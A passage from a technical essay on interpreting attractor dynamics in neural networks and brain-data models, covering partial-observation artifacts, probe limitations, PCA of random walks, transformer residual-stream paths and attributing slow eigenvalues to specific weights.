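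On the adding task, plain recurrent networks stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. This difference matters to a mechanist because removing the slowest direction should erase the total in a plain network but only part of it in a gated one. Both kinds of network have a line attractor, so knowing that a network has one isn't enough to predict what the removal will do.

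### A line attractor that was not there

Neuroscientists cannot read the weights of a brain, so they often record some of its neurons, train a recurrent network to reproduce the recordings, and look for attractors in the trained network. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this approach on simulated circuits whose mechanisms they knew.

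A circuit with a line attractor can add up an input over time. So can a *feedforward chain*, in which each stage passes its activity to the next and none sustains itself. The chain retains a signal only while the signal travels along it, and all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording, which it reproduced very well. In both models, one disturbance lasted more than 64 times as long as the next longest. Earlier researchers had taken a factor of two as a sign of a line attractor. By that standard both circuits have a line attractor, which is true of the first circuit but not of the chain.

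A short calculation shows how a chain can pass for an attractor. Suppose random noise drives every unit, and measure time in units of a single unit's decay time. A unit that doesn't excite itself weakens fast fluctuations, multiplying the power at frequency ω by 1/(1 + ω²). The last unit in a long chain receives its own noise, which it weakens once, its neighbour's noise, weakened twice, and so on. The total power is

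1/(1 + ω²) + 1/(1 + ω²)² + 1/(1 + ω²)³ + … = 1/ω²

A unit that stores everything it receives, dx/dt = noise, also has power 1/ω². If the chain is endless, no recording of its last unit alone, however long, can distinguish the chain from the storing unit. A single push can distinguish them, because the storing unit keeps the push indefinitely, while the last unit of the chain loses more than 99 percent of it within five decay times.

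More generally, Qian and colleagues show that as the chain grows and the recorded part stays the same size, the fitted model approaches the recorded part of the chain, except that the unit receiving input from the unrecorded part instead excites itself just enough to offset its leak. In circuits with symmetric connections, partial recording does not exaggerate the longest memory in this way. In nonlinear networks, partial recording can also produce stable points and cycles that the real circuit lacks.

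Later studies have looked for remedies. One is to record more neurons, since *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that very sparse recordings can distort the reconstructed dynamics even when the equations are known. Another is to add information about the wiring. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain. One model largely missed the signals that one group of neurons sent to another and replaced them with feedback inside the receiving group. A second model, given the possible connections between the two groups but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of signs and strengths.

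A third remedy is to disturb the system. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a model fitted to recordings with interventions recovers the hidden states up to stretching, rotating and shifting. None of these would change the number of attractors or their stability. One condition is that different hidden states produce different recordings, which is violated by a chain whose upstream units nobody recorded.

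The same issue arises with a claimed line attractor in the hypothalamus. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* bases its conclusion on a fitted model and acknowledges that a definitive test requires perturbing neural activity. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* also argues for perturbation, and notes that nobody had reported such a perturbation for a continuous attractor in a mammal. If the line attractor exists, activity pushed along the line should stay at its new position, and activity pushed off the line should return to it.

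### Right states, wrong dynamics

Recovering a system's hidden variables doesn't guarantee recovering the rule that changes them. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, used a famous model of the nerve impulse to separate the two. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations contain the voltage across the cell membrane and three hidden gating variables, n, m and h, which control the flow of ions. Each gating variable x follows

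dx/dt = (x∞ − x)/τ

where the voltage sets both the target x∞ and the time constant τ.

Zang and colleagues trained a model on simulated currents and voltages alone, then fitted a decoder to read the gating variables from the model's state. In experiments that held the voltage at chosen values, the decoder recovered the gating variable m with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the rates of change that the model implied for m agreed poorly with those given by the true equations.

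One reason is that m changes fast. If the decoded value is off by e, the rate that the true equation gives for it is off by e/τ. For an error of 0.01 and a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, the rate is off by 0.1 per millisecond. The model can also make an error in how it moves the decoded value, which can add to the first error or cancel it. The high score is also less impressive than it looks, because the voltage alone gave an R² of 0.976.

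The same caution applies to probes trained on looped models and puzzle solvers. Even if the network uses the variable a probe reads, it may update that variable by a different rule from the one the analyst assumes. To check the rule, the analyst has to test whether the variable changes as the rule predicts, including after an intervention.

### A random walk that seems to settle

Researchers who study an artificial network can record its whole state, so they do not need to fit a model to a fraction of it. But a plot of the first two *principal components*, the directions in which the state varies most, discards most of the state. It can also make the network appear to settle when it does not.

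Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what such a plot shows for a path made of random steps. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variation. The first two components account for 61 and 15 percent, or about three-quarters together, even though the path has no preferred direction. A high share for the first two components is therefore weak evidence that a single path follows simple dynamics.

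The plot also looks smooth. At step t of n, the position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The first two components trace a parabola, and a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves. The plotted point slows to a halt at the end of this curve, so someone expecting an attractor would think they saw one. During the last tenth of the walk, the point covers only 2.4 percent of its range along the first component, although the actual steps don't get any shorter.

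Several checks guard against this. The simplest is to measure the steps in the full space, since they shrink if the state settles but not if it follows a random walk. One can also find the two directions from some runs and measure how much of the variation in other runs they capture. In 10,000 dimensions, two fixed directions would capture only about 0.02 percent of the variation in a new random walk with equal noise in every direction. The most direct check is to push the state away from the supposed attractor and see whether it returns.

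None of these checks shows what happens in the directions the plot leaves out. The sentiment network's response to "not" was in such directions.

Noise also makes distances misleading. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk in which each step removes a share α of the distance to a central point. In many dimensions, the state ends up wandering at a distance from that point of about 1/√(α(2 − α)) times the length of a random step, which is 2.3 times for α = 0.1. A noisy state can therefore settle as much as it ever will without coming close to its attractor.

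### Attractors in networks that do not loop

Some researchers apply the language of attractors to networks that run only once. An *autoencoder*, for instance, consists of an encoder E, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D, which turns z back into an image. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, feed the decoded image back into the encoder again and again:

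z(k+1) = E(D(z(k)))

Fumero and colleagues argue that training usually makes this map draw nearby points together, so that repeating it leads to attractors. In 30 autoencoders trained on small images, the attractors resembled individual training images when z had few numbers (2 to 16) and became more general when it had more. They also found attractors in the much larger autoencoder used by the image generator Stable Diffusion, by repeating the map from random noise. Combining these attractors reproduced images from six datasets better than combining random directions did.

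They also used the paths to detect images unlike the training data, by measuring how far each path stayed from the attractors of training images. On four datasets of unfamiliar images, this score ranked a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one 91 to 93 percent of the time. The comparison method, based on distances to 2,000 neighbours, did so 32 to 89 percent of the time. It was a weak competitor, since it did worse than chance on two datasets. Still, paths from noise and from training images differed even when they led to similar attractors, so the paths contained information that the end states lacked.

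The analyst produces this path by running the autoencoder repeatedly. In ordinary use, the model encodes an image once and decodes it once. Its output, D(z(0)), exists before the first step to z(1), so the path towards the attractors can't be the reason for that output. The attractors can still show what the weights have learned. Fumero and colleagues add that their method does not carry over directly to classifiers, because a classifier's output cannot go back in as input.

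In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied a path that the language model Llama 3.1 8B does follow. Each of the model's 32 layers adds twice to the *residual stream*, a list of 4,096 running totals kept for each token. They treated these 64 additions as time steps and followed the stream at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

The steps grew longer through the network, most steeply in the last third, whereas the steps of a settling state shrink. Fernando and Guitchounts still tested for attractors by replacing the stream at various layers with points from a grid in the plane of its first two principal components. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path returned fairly close to its usual course. After replacements at layer 0 or layer 31, it often ended far away. They conclude that the attractor-like behaviour is strongest in the lower layers,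 but the path recovered better after replacements in the middle ones. The failure at layer 31 is hard to interpret because the network has almost no layers left in which to recover.

Each replacement also erased everything outside the plane, a much more drastic change than a push. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such a large change may not show how the model responds to subtler ones, and suggest adding noise or swapping in the stream from another text.

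Even a robust return would not make the path a settling trajectory. Every layer has its own weights, so there is no single update rule and nothing to keep the state at rest. A point that layer 10 leaves unchanged may move in layer 11. Suppose layer k halves a number and adds k:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path from 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 | 6.13 | 8.06 |
| Path from 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.75 | 8.38 |

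The two paths merge, so the network corrects disturbances, but both keep climbing and would never reach a stable state. Self-correction in a transformer explains why a disturbance has little effect on the output, but not why the network produces that output. Explaining that requires examining what each layer adds.

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted the value of each of the 4,096 units against its rate of change from step to step. The average unit made 10.7 turns, which they liken to an unstable repeating orbit. The turns disappeared when they shuffled the order of the layers. But almost any fluctuating quantity turns in this plot, because its value rises whenever the rate is positive and falls whenever it is negative. With the rate calculated as the average of two neighbouring steps, a random walk with independent, normally distributed steps makes about 11 turns over 64 points. The turns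 are no evidence of an orbit unless they differ from those of a random walk.

The autoencoder's path follows a fixed rule and can reach an attractor, but the model never takes that path in ordinary use. The transformer takes its path every time it runs, but has no fixed rule that would let it settle. A looped language model has a fixed rule and follows it in ordinary use, because it repeats the same block.

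### Tracing an attractor to the weights

By removing the modifier directions from the sentiment network, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo showed that the network uses them, but not which weights create them. An exact formula relates a slow direction at a fixed point to the weights that create it.

Let r be the slow direction, with one entry per unit, and let l measure how strongly a push on each unit feeds into it. (These are the right and left eigenvectors of the Jacobian J, scaled so that the products lᵢrᵢ add up to 1.) The eigenvalue is then

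λ = Σ lᵢJᵢⱼrⱼ

summed over all pairs of units. Each term is the share of the eigenvalue that comes from the influence of unit j on unit i.

For example, the two mutually inhibiting units from the last section store the difference x₁ − x₂, whose eigenvalue is 0. For these units, r = (1, −1), l = (½, −½), and every entry of J is −1.

| Source | Share of the eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Leak of unit 1 | −½ |
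| Leak of unit 2 | −½ |
| Inhibition of unit 1 by unit 2 | +½ |
| Inhibition of unit 2 by unit 1 | +½ |

The difference persists because mutual inhibition exactly cancels the leak. If the inhibition weakens by one percent, from 1 to 0.99, the eigenvalue becomes −0.01 and the difference decays slowly, as in Ságodi and colleagues' example. This account includes the parts and causal relations that Kaplan and Craver ask for, and it also explains the line attractor.

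Another circuit could store the same difference without inhibition if each unit excited itself just enough to offset its own leak. We couldn't distinguish the two circuits by watching the stored difference, but we could by cutting the connections between the units, because the first circuit would lose the difference within a few units of time and the second would be unaffected.

A trained network has many shares, and they hold only near the fixed point, so they need testing. Subtracting c times the matrix with entries rᵢlⱼ from the Jacobian lowers the slow eigenvalue by c and leaves the others unchanged. In a plain recurrent network with tanh units, each row of the Jacobian is a row of the weight matrix multiplied by the slope of that unit's activation function, so one can calculate the corresponding change to the weights.

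In a sentiment network, for instance, such an edit could lower the slowest eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.9. The network should then lose information about the start of a long review but still classify short phrases correctly. A random edit of the same size should do much less harm. In a gated network that spreads the total over many slow directions, editing one direction should erase only part of the total.
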